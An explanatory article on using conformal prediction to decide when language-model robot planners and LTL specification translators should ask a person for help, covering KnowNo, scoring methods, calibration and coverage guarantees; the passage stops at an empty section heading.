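# Conformal prediction for deciding when language-model robot planners and specification translators ask for help

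## Why a robot that follows language needs to know when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictor's single answer with a set of answers, sized to contain the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance. Since 2023, robotics researchers have applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The robot acts if the set contains only one reading of the instruction, and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

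*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with an example. A person who wants some food heated tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person means the plastic one. If the robot put the metal one in, it would have followed the instruction as worded, but it could damage the microwave or even start a fire. Asking which bowl to use would take a few seconds.

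A robot that asks about everything is not much use either, since the user may as well do the job alone. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted the robot to ask often enough to reach a success rate that the user specifies, but no more often than that requires. They named their system KnowNo, for "Know When You Don't Know".

### Planning in words, and two ways it goes wrong

A language-model planner is a large language model that takes an instruction and a text description of the scene and writes what the robot should do next. The output may be a phrase such as "pick up the Coke" or a few lines of code, which a separate control module turns into motion. These planners are attractive because the model has general knowledge from its training text, so nobody has to program in advance that a rotten apple belongs in the compost. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, lists goals,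 multi-step plans, executable code and constraints among these models' outputs from free-form instructions.

Many systems divide the work between models. In the household planner *HELP* (2025), one language model breaks an instruction into subtasks such as "Pick up the shirt", and a second writes each subtask as pseudocode that fits the robot's available actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs a reasoning model, which makes the plan, with a model that converts images and language into motor control. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoid robots have this two-model design, and that Google DeepMind says its own series can automate chores that are hundreds of steps long. The second model carries out the plan it receives, so if the first misreads the instruction, the robot can competently carry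 out the wrong plan.

Misreadings have two sources, and the first is ambiguity in the instruction. Ren and colleagues define a scenario as an environment, an instruction and the goal the person has in mind. The instruction may reveal only part of the goal, so two scenarios with the same kitchen and the same instruction can require different actions. In one of their test cases, the person says "Put the Coke in the drawer" in front of two closed drawers, and the goal is equally likely to be the top or bottom drawer. No model, however capable, can tell from the sentence which drawer the person wants.

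Everyday speech is often ambiguous. "A few blocks" may mean two or three, "next to the green bowl" could refer to any of four sides, and a request to sort food into what the speaker likes and dislikes depends on tastes the speaker has only partly described. Some ambiguity is harmless. If someone asks for a cola and would be happy with Coke or Pepsi, the robot can bring either one without asking.

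The other source is the model. Language models hallucinate, producing fluent output with no basis in fact, often with high confidence. Ren and colleagues cite planners that referred to objects not observed in the scene or called motion routines that may not exist. In such cases the instruction may be clear, and a better model would get it right.

The microwave example mixes the two. The sentence could refer to either bowl, but a planner that takes into account that metal is unsafe in a microwave can choose the plastic one without asking. A planner that misses this may have similar confidence in both bowls, in which case it should ask, or it may choose the metal one with high confidence. The second case is more dangerous because the model's confidence doesn't reveal the mistake.

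### Translating the instruction into a formula

Some systems use the language model only as a specification translator. The model rewrites the instruction as a formula in a formal language, and a conventional planning algorithm then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the formula true. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConformalNL2LTL* that when the robot does the wrong thing, an engineer can look at the formula and tell whether the translation or the planning was at fault, which is hard to do when one model maps words straight to actions.

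The formal language is usually linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its basic units are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". Operators combine them into requirements on the whole sequence of events. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Symbol | Read as | True when | Example for a robot |
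|---|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false | ¬kitchen: the robot is outside the kitchen |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true | kitchen ∧ holding_cup: it is in the kitchen with a cup |
| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later moment | ◇kitchen: it gets to the kitchen sooner or later |
| □φ | always φ | φ is true now and at every later moment | □¬stairs: it never goes onto the stairs |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ becomes true at some moment, and φ is true at every moment before that | ¬storage U holding_box: it stays out of storage until it has the box |

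Sundarsingh and colleagues give the instruction "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" as an example. The robot can move to places, pick things up and put them down, and the translation needs three atomic propositions. The first, p_red_box, is true if the robot has picked up the red box. The second, storage, is true if the robot is in the storage area, and the third, pd, is true if it has placed the object it was carrying. The formula is

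◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd))

The formula ◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)) means that eventually the robot has picked up the red box and, from that point, eventually it is in storage and has put down what it was carrying. The second "eventually" is inside the brackets of the first, which sets the order of events. If the translator had placed one bracket differently and written ◇p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd), which has the same propositions and operators, the robot could satisfy the formula by first leaving some other object in storage and only then picking up the red box.

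Even the correct version of the formula allows an unintended plan. The proposition pd refers to whatever the robot is carrying, so the robot could pick up the red box, drop it in the corridor, deliver a different box and still satisfy the formula. A planner that looks for short plans is unlikely to do this.

Sundarsingh and colleagues judge a translation by semantic equivalence, meaning that a plan satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the instruction. Some LTL planners are proven to produce plans that satisfy the formula they receive, but if the formula is wrong, the planner will find a correct plan for the wrong task. Translation therefore doesn't remove the original difficulty, because the instruction can still have several readings and the model can still confidently produce a wrong formula.

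### Why a cut-off on confidence is not enough

The obvious remedy is to have the robot ask for help whenever the model is unsure, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the model. In a baseline that Ren and colleagues call Binary, the model writes its most likely action and then completes a line that begins "Certain/Uncertain:". The robot asks for help if the answer is "Uncertain". Inner Monologue, an earlier language-model planner, triggered human help this way.

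The procedure does not use the user's target failure rate, ε. A hospital that can accept one failure in a hundred tasks and a hobbyist who would accept one in five get the same questions from the same prompt. An engineer can reword the prompt to make the model more or less cautious, but cannot tell beforehand what failure rate the new wording will produce.

A numerical cut-off seems better because the user can adjust it, but the model's confidence scores are not true probabilities, and how far they are off depends on the task. If they were true probabilities, a robot that acted when the model gave its preferred option a confidence of 0.8 or more, and asked otherwise, would be right at least eight times in ten when it acted. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence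 of 88% against 79% correct answers. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions. But when the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2% and they were right 9.6% of the time. A cut-off tuned on easy requests would thus let through more failures on hard ones.

The error also depends on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random among four choices while reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly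 all its confidence values were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so moving a cut-off from 40% to 75% would have changed which side of it almost none of the answers fell on.

A good enough model might make a plain cut-off safe for some tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6, at the top of that ranking, was underconfident on all four types of question. A robot that was underconfident in the same way would ask more often than it needed to. The figures may not apply directly to robots, because both studies used quiz questions and the confidence that models state in words. Robot planners mostly take their scores from the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word, or from how often it repeats an answer. For robots too, the link between a score and a success rate varies with the model and the task, so somebody has to measure it for the robot in question.

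Setting the cut-off by adding up the scores does not help either. Ren and colleagues include this method as a baseline called Simple Set, which ranks the options and adds them to a set, most confident first, until their scores sum to more than 1 − ε. The user can choose the target failure rate ε, but it is a reliable guide to the actual failure rate only if the scores are true probabilities.

### The loop from instruction to question

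Conformal prediction uses the model's confidence scores without adjusting them and sets the cut-off from examples. Before the robot goes into service, its developers collect a calibration set of perhaps a few hundred scenarios in which they know what the person wanted and have marked the correct option. For each scenario, they record how much confidence the model gave to the correct option. The cut-off has to be low if that confidence was often very low, but can be high if it was nearly always high. The calculation yields a threshold q̂, and the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. Provided that new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios in the right sense, the options it keeps will include the correct one at a rate of at least 1 − ε.

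With the threshold in hand, the robot goes through five steps each time it has to decide something:

1. The language model proposes several options for what to do next. In the kitchen these might be putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, putting the metal bowl in the microwave, and a few others.
2. The model gives each option a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The robot discards the options that score below 1 − q̂. Those that remain form the prediction set.
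4. If the prediction set is a singleton, meaning that it has exactly one option in it, the robot carries that option out without asking.
5. Otherwise the robot asks a person for help. When several options remain it shows them, and the person picks the right one, or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

In a made-up example, q̂ is 0.8, so an option needs a score of at least 0.2 to stay in the set. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, and the other options share the remaining 0.12. Only the two bowls stay, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might have been 0.94 and 0.02, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

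Now suppose the model gives 0.94 to the metal bowl. The set again contains only one option, so the robot acts without asking and takes the wrong action. The loop cannot detect this particular mistake, but calibration limits how often such mistakes happen over many scenarios. It does not distinguish ambiguous instructions from model errors, because both appear in the calibration set as low confidence in the correct option.

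The user chooses ε, and a smaller value allows fewer mistakes but makes the robot ask for help more often. This is because a smaller ε lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so more sets contain several options. The loop also works for a specification translator. Sundarsingh and colleagues have the language model build the formula one piece at a time, so the options at each step are the operators or atomic propositions that could come next.

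### Where the method comes from

The mathematics of conformal prediction is much older than language-model robot planners. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces it to Moscow State University, where Vladimir Vovk studied under Andrey Kolmogorov and worked on what makes a finite sequence look random. In a long row of zeros with a single 1, the 1 stands out, so a very short computer program can pick it out. To pick out a particular zero, the program would have to state its position, because the zero is so typical. This measure of how far an item stands out from its neighbours became the nonconformity score, which in robot planning is one minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct option.

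Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. The early version required refitting the predictor for every candidate answer, which is infeasible with a large language model. In 2002 Vovk and collaborators, including Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, developed a variant that fits the predictor once and calibrates it on separate data. Language-model planners use this variant. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (published in 2005) with Vovk and Gammerman. Shafer and Vovk (2007) explain in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that the method works on top of any predictor, from a nearest-neighbour rule to a neural network, and that the ideal outcome in classification is a set with just one label.

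Before KnowNo, roboticists had used conformal prediction to detect faults, forecast the paths of moving objects and plan routes around them. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, presented KnowNo at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023. To their knowledge, it was the first use of conformal prediction for planning in language. Sundarsingh and colleagues make the same claim for translating instructions into LTL.

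## Turning an instruction into a list of scored options

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Before a robot can apply a threshold, its developers have to turn this output into a short list of scored options.

### Why the probability of a sentence is a poor score

The model already implies a probability for any sentence. For a next step y made of tokens σ₁ to σₖ, it is the product of the token probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

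p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

A step's score is the product of its token probabilities. None of these is larger than 1, so the score tends to shrink as the step gets longer. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token step scores 0.59 and a fifteen-token step scores 0.21.

A second problem is that the model splits a plan's probability among its paraphrases. Ren and colleagues give the example of "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it", which describe the same plan. Suppose the model gives the right plan a probability of 0.8, spread evenly over eight wordings. Each wording then scores 0.1, so a wrong plan with a single natural wording and the remaining 0.2 scores highest.

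Perplexity, a standard measure in language modelling, corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. Ren and colleagues calibrated their simulated tabletop robot separately with sentence probability, perplexity and the letter scores that KnowNo uses, each at a target failure rate of 15%. The table gives the help rates.

| Ambiguity in the instruction | Variance in option length | Letter scores | Sentence probability | Perplexity |
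|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute (a bowl called a "receptacle") | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Spatial ("next to") | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Numeric ("a few blocks") | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Scoring whole sentences hurt performance most where the options varied most in length. On the numeric tasks, both sentence-level scores left an average of 4.06 options in the prediction set, compared with 2.17 when scoring letters. But perplexity, which adjusts for length, did no better than the raw product of token probabilities, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also makes the model's confidence more accurate.

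### Five letters instead of five sentences

KnowNo prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a scene, a request and four possible next steps that differ in meaning. It ends with the current scene and request, and the model writes four possible next steps for them. In one case the counter held a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi, and the request was to put the Coke in the drawer. The model's four options were picking up the Coke, putting the Coke in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer, and picking up the Pepsi.

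The program then adds a fifth entry, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. The second prompt shows the list and asks for the letter of the correct option. The program reads the model's probability for each letter as the next token and normalises these probabilities to get the confidence scores.

Each option is now represented by one token, regardless of its length, and each plan should appear on the list only once. The format also resembles the multiple-choice tests in the model's training text. The worked examples make distinct options more likely but don't guarantee them. In the Coke example, "pick up the Coke" is the first half of two other entries, so some probability may still be split between overlapping plans.

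Ren and colleagues use "option E" to refer to the fifth entry's content, whatever letter the entry has after the shuffle. In the Coke example, the letter was D.

### When the model prefers certain letters

The option letters can also bias the scores. Ren and colleagues mostly used Google's PaLM-2L, but they also ran the office-kitchen tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured D and E over A and B. This preference is pure error, because the program shuffles the options and the letter carries no information about which one is right. At a target failure rate of 15%, the help rate was 86% with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM-2L, and the average set had 2.50 options with GPT-3.5 and 2.22 with PaLM-2L. The plan was still right in 87% of scenarios with either model.

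The bias makes the robot ask more questions but does not reduce coverage. Suppose a model gives the correct option a score of 0.7 when it is labelled C, D or E, but only 0.25 when it is labelled A or B, which happens in two out of five scenarios. To keep the correct option in 85% of scenarios, the cut-off can be no higher than 0.25, whereas without the bias it could be 0.7. At 0.25, many wrong options labelled D or E also enter the set, so the robot asks more often. The set still contains the correct option at the promised rate because the calibration scenarios have the same bias as the new ones.

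### What the models of 2026 reveal

KnowNo needs the probabilities of all five letters. The leading commercial models of 2026 often don't supply them, especially when they write a chain of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before answering. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the loss of token probabilities to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

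Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found a partial workaround. They got token probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 by setting the reasoning effort to "none". This reliably gave the probability of the chosen token, but requests for the next most likely tokens, which KnowNo needs, often ended in a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a developer found that the probabilities came back empty whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format.

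Even this route may not work for newer models. EvoLink, a company that resells access to models, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept the "none" setting. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports getting no token probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list "always-on adaptive thinking" as a feature of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, launched on November 9. Much of this evidence comes from individual users' tests, and the companies can change what they expose at any time.

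Access to the letter probabilities would not settle the matter, because hidden reasoning changes what they mean. Write r for a particular chain of reasoning. The model's overall probability for answer A is

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r), summed over all the chains it might write.

A single run gives only P(A | r) for the one chain r that the model wrote. By the end of that chain the model has usually settled on an option, and that option's letter may get 0.99. If the model settles on the plastic bowl in seven runs out of ten and on the metal bowl in three, that split is the useful measure of its uncertainty, and a single run doesn't show it. The calibration would still be valid with single-run scores. But if the model settled on a wrong option in more than a share ε of scenarios, the cut-off would have to drop to the tiny scores that correct options receive in those cases, and the prediction sets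 would fill with wrong options. The same applies to open-weight reasoning models, even though developers who run them locally can read every token probability.

### Scoring by repeated sampling

The alternative is to put the same question to the model several times and count the answers, which needs no access to token probabilities and averages over different chains of reasoning. Sundarsingh and colleagues do this each time their translator has to choose the next piece of a formula:

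1. The program sends the same prompt to the model m times. In most of their experiments m is 10.
2. It discards invalid answers, such as operators outside the permitted list, atomic propositions that break the naming rules, and answers with several pieces at once.
3. It merges atomic propositions that mean the same thing, keeping the more frequent wording.
4. It divides the count for each remaining answer by the number of valid answers. The result is the confidence score.

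They illustrate this with the red-box instruction. The formula so far is "◇(", and the program samples five answers.

| Answer | Times sampled | Share of valid answers | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_red_box | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| p_red_package | 1 | 0.25 | merged into p_red_box |
| p_green_bottle | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| pre%blocks | 1 | discarded as invalid | |

To decide whether two names are synonyms, the program converts them into vectors and computes their cosine similarity, which is higher when the vectors point in closer directions. In the example, "red box" and "red package" score 0.8, above the 0.75 cut-off for merging. Without merging, the robot may get no answer. If the calibrated confidence cut-off were 0.6, none of the unmerged answers would reach it and the set would be empty, but after merging, p_red_box would be the only answer to pass.

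Merging can also erase a real difference, as it would in a warehouse with both a red box and a red package. Sundarsingh and colleagues reduce this risk by never merging names with different identifying numbers, such as box_1 and package_2. The remaining errors do not break the guarantee as long as m and the merging cut-off are the same in calibration and in use, because the calibration scores then include the same errors.

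Frequencies are rough estimates. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculated how many samples it takes to estimate a model's probability for an answer to within a margin e, with 95% confidence:

number of samples ≥ (1.96 / 2e)²

A margin of error of one percentage point requires 9,604 samples for each question, and ten samples give a margin of about 31 points. The approach can still work because conformal prediction needs scores that rank answers well, not accurate probabilities, and Su and colleagues found that more frequent answers tended to have higher model probabilities.

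Ranking by raw frequency produces many ties, however. With ten samples there are only ten possible non-zero frequencies, so a cut-off has to admit or reject large groups of answers together. Su and colleagues break the ties by adding two terms to the nonconformity score:

nonconformity = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S

F is the frequency of the answer. H is the normalised entropy of the samples, which is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if they are all different. H distinguishes answers to different questions, so an answer sampled three times in ten counts for less if the other seven samples are scattered. S is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the most frequent answer to the same question. It distinguishes equally frequent answers to one question. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from a separate set of examples.

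On trivia questions with a target failure rate of 20%, the two terms reduced the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27. The full method had slightly smaller sets than standard conformal prediction on token probabilities on the TriviaQA dataset at that rate (2.19 against 2.25). On WebQuestions, its sets were larger at a target of 35% (5.33 against 4.61) but smaller at 50% (1.06 against 1.39). Counting answers seems to lose little compared with using token probabilities, at least on short factual questions. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) supports this. Across its four models and six datasets, an uncertainty measure generally did better when based on frequencies than on token probabilities.

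*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses only the rank order of the sampled answers. The paper describes its score as the first to give conformal guarantees without access to a model's internals, but Su and colleagues had already done this in 2024.

### When the correct option is not on the list

A threshold can only remove options from a list. Let L be the list, C the prediction set that remains after thresholding, and y* the correct option. Since C is part of L,

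P(y* ∈ C) ≤ P(y* ∈ L) = 1 − P(y* ∉ L)

If the correct option is missing from the list in more than a share ε of scenarios, no threshold can achieve the 1 − ε coverage that the user asked for. For example, if ε is 10% and the correct option is missing in 12% of scenarios, even a robot that always keeps every option reaches only 88% coverage, below the 90% target.

The problem appears in calibration when the model never samples the correct answer. Sundarsingh and colleagues give that answer a frequency of 0, and so a nonconformity score of 1, while Su and colleagues give it an infinite score. If this happens too often in Sundarsingh and colleagues' method, q̂ rises to 1 and the confidence cut-off falls to 0. In theory, the prediction set then contains everything the model could write, including the correct answer. But their program checks only the answers it has sampled, so the set it builds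 still lacks any correct answer that was never sampled.

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest feasible target error rate by counting the calibration questions for which no sampled answer is right and dividing by N + 1. In tests with five models and six question-answering datasets, coverage typically fell short for targets below this estimate and held for targets above it.

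The estimate is slightly too low, because the rule for choosing a threshold counts one additional failure, for the new question. If the correct answer is missing in 40 of 400 calibration scenarios, the estimated minimum is 40/401, just under 10%, but the rule requires a target of at least 41/401, or 10.2%. A user who chose ε = 10% would be above the estimated minimum but find that no threshold qualifies.

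More samples lower the minimum, but Li and colleagues found diminishing returns. Ren and colleagues found a related limit with a baseline that scored each option by how often the model chose it across 20 differently worded prompts. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, so it scored zero, and beyond a certain point more help stopped improving the success rate.

Option E, "an option not listed here", removes the limit by making the list complete. If none of the model's four proposals is right in a calibration scenario, the person labelling it marks option E as correct. Every scenario then has a correct entry on the list, so P(y* ∉ L) is zero. In use, if option E is in the prediction set and is the right choice, the person tells the robot the missing action. If the set contains only option E, the robot has no action to carry out, so it has to ask then too.

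The drawback is that the person sometimes has to come up with an action instead of picking one. In the example above, the four real proposals miss the correct action in 12% of scenarios and the robot may fail in at most 10%, so the person must supply the action in at least 2%. The robot must also be able to carry out what the person describes. Sundarsingh and colleagues' translator has no such option. If it asks the user to choose and the correct piece is missing, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

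Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, apply the same idea to sampled answers by adding a label called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not produced. A set containing this label is certain to cover the correct answer but gives the user very little information, so they try to include the label as rarely as possible. To do this, they need to estimate the chance that the correct answer is still unseen. They start from the Good–Turing estimator, which in its basic form is the share of samples that appeared exactly once. If three of ten samples appeared only once, the estimate is 30%.

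The estimator measures how much of the model's range of answers remains unseen, which may have little to do with whether those answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times in a row gets an estimate of zero. Noorani and colleagues therefore still calibrate against known correct answers, which lowers the threshold for including "Everything Else" if the model is often wrong in this way.

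## Calibrating the threshold and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct option in at least a fraction 1 − ε of scenarios, whichever language model supplies the confidence scores. The guarantee follows from one assumption about the scenarios and a short argument about ranks.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee assumes that the scenarios are exchangeable. A sequence of random scenarios Z₁, …, Zₙ is exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged, so the same scenarios are equally likely to come in any order.

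Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose a robot has logged 21 requests, and its developers shuffle them, calibrate on the first 20 and test on the last. The draws depend on each other because a request in the calibration set cannot also be the test request. They are still exchangeable because each of the 21 requests is equally likely to come last. Moving the robot to a home unlike those in its calibration set breaks the exchangeability assumption, and the guarantee may then fail.

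Each scenario yields one nonconformity score, and if the program computes every score in the same way, the scores are exchangeable too. The developers therefore have to choose the model, the prompt and the scoring method before they use the calibration set. If they try two prompts on the calibration scenarios and keep the one that does better, that prompt may suit those scenarios better than new ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. They can avoid this by using a separate set of examples to choose the prompt.

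### Setting the threshold

The variant that language-model planners use is called split conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. The developers collect N scenarios and mark the correct option in each.
2. They run the model on each scenario and record the nonconformity score, which is one minus the confidence in the correct option.
3. They sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. They compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest score.
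5. In each new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

Take a made-up calibration set of 20 scenarios with these sorted scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.46, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, **0.79**, 0.88, 0.95

The user accepts a failure rate of 15%, so the threshold is the score at rank (20 + 1) × 0.85 = 17.85, rounded up to 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.79, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.21 to stay in the set. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, both stay and the robot asks for help.

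### Why the guarantee holds

The new scenario also has a nonconformity score, S, which the robot cannot compute because it doesn't know which option is correct. The correct option is in the set exactly when its confidence is at least 1 − q̂, or equivalently, when S is at most q̂.

We sort S together with the 20 calibration scores, assuming for now that no two of the 21 scores are equal. Since the scores are exchangeable, S is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks.

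If S is below the 18th smallest calibration score, at most 17 calibration scores are smaller than S, so its rank is 18 or lower. If S is above it, at least 18 calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is 19 or higher. The correct option therefore stays exactly when S has one of the lowest 18 ranks out of 21, which has a probability of 18/21, or 85.7%. In general,

P(correct option in the set) = k / (N + 1) = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

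Ties can only help, because an option exactly at the cut-off stays in.

The argument also explains why the formula has N + 1 in it and not N. A developer might reason that 85% of 20 is 17 and use the 17th smallest score, 0.66. That threshold covers 17 of the 20 calibration scenarios, exactly the target, but it covers a new scenario with a probability of only 17/21, or 81%. The correct rule treats the new scenario as one more failure. If m calibration scores are above the threshold, it requires

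(m + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ ε

With N = 20 and ε = 0.15, at most two scores may be above the threshold, because two give 3/21 (14.3%) and three would give 4/21 (19.0%), which is more than ε.

Rounding up makes the set slightly larger than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(N + 1), which is under five percentage points for 20 scenarios and about a quarter of a point for 400.

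Ties can raise coverage further, and they are common when the confidence score is the share of ten sampled answers. If all ten samples are correct in 95% of scenarios, most calibration scores are zero. With enough calibration scenarios, q̂ will almost certainly be zero too, and coverage will be 95% even if the user asked for 85%.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The k-th smallest score exists only if k is at most N. This requires (N + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ N, which rearranges to

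N ≥ (1 − ε) / ε

A target failure rate of 5% needs at least 19 calibration scenarios, and 1% needs at least 99.

With fewer scenarios, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set must include every option rather than none, since an empty set never contains the correct one. In KnowNo, the set would always contain all five options. The guarantee would still hold, but the robot would be useless because it would ask for help before every action.

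Software can hide this problem. Suppose a developer has 50 scenarios and wants a failure rate of 1%. The formula selects the 51st smallest of 50 scores, which doesn't exist, and a program might return the largest score instead without warning. Coverage would then be 50/51, or 98.0%, and the failure rate would be about twice what the developer wanted.

### An average over calibration sets

The probability of 18/21 is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over the random draws of both the new scenario and the calibration set. But a robot's developers usually calibrate once and then use the same threshold for thousands of requests. If their calibration set happened to contain mostly easy scenarios, the threshold will be too low for every later request.

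For a fixed threshold q̂, coverage is the share of scenarios with a score of at most q̂, which is the percentile of q̂ among all the scores that the robot could produce. If the scores have a continuous distribution, their percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest of the N calibration scores, coverage varies between calibration sets with the same distribution as the k-th smallest of N random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k.

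With the 20 scenarios in the example, coverage averages 85.7% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. Around 40% of calibration sets would give coverage below the 85% target, and about 9% below 75%.

This calculation requires the scenarios to be independent, not just exchangeable. In the example with 21 logged requests, the 20 used for calibration determine which one is left for the test. If the scores are all different, coverage given the calibration set is therefore either 100% or zero. Coverage still averages 18/21 over all orderings of the requests, so the marginal guarantee holds, but we learn little from it about any one calibration set.

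### Guaranteeing coverage for one calibration set

Developers can protect themselves by calibrating at a stricter failure rate than the one they promise. Call the stricter rate ε̂, and let δ be the chance they accept of drawing a calibration set that breaks the promise. Ren and colleagues use the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set:

coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

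A Beta-distributed variable with those parameters falls below the right-hand side with probability δ, and the brackets around (N + 1)ε̂ mean rounding down. The developers look for the largest ε̂ that keeps the right-hand side at or above 1 − ε.

KnowNo uses N = 400 and δ = 0.01. For a target failure rate of 15%, the largest v that works is 44, which corresponds to an ε̂ between 11.0% and 11.2%. The table compares this with calibrating directly at 15%.

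| | Calibrating at 15% | Calibrating at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Score used as the threshold | 341st smallest | 357th smallest |
| Calibration scores ranked above it | 59 | 43 |
| Average coverage | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Coverage that 99% of calibration sets reach | 80.6% | 85.1% |

Meeting the stronger guarantee requires average coverage about four percentage points higher than the user asked for, so the robot asks more questions. More calibration data narrows this gap. With 2,000 scenarios, the developers could calibrate at an error level of about 13%.

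The bound comes from Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, who also gives a version that needs no Beta distribution:

ε̂ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

It is easier to compute but cruder. For KnowNo's numbers it gives an ε̂ of 7.4%, so the threshold is the 372nd smallest score and the robot asks for help more often than the exact calculation requires.

The promise for a single calibration set also needs more scenarios to be possible at all. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score. Even this fails if all N scores happen to fall within the lowest 1 − ε of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − ε)ᴺ. That probability has to be at most δ. For δ = 0.01, the minimum sizes are:

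| Target failure rate | Scenarios for the marginal guarantee | Scenarios for the guarantee that 99% of calibration sets meet |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 10% | 9 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |

KnowNo's 400 scenarios would thus be more than enough for a marginal guarantee at a 1% failure rate, but 59 too few for the stronger guarantee. Labeling the rest would not take long, since Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for 400 single-step scenarios. With the minimum number of scenarios for either guarantee, though, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one scenario in which the model did very badly can fill every later prediction set with wrong options.

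Both guarantees are averages over new scenarios. Neither promises 85% coverage for each individual request, however good the calibration set is.

### What bad scores cost

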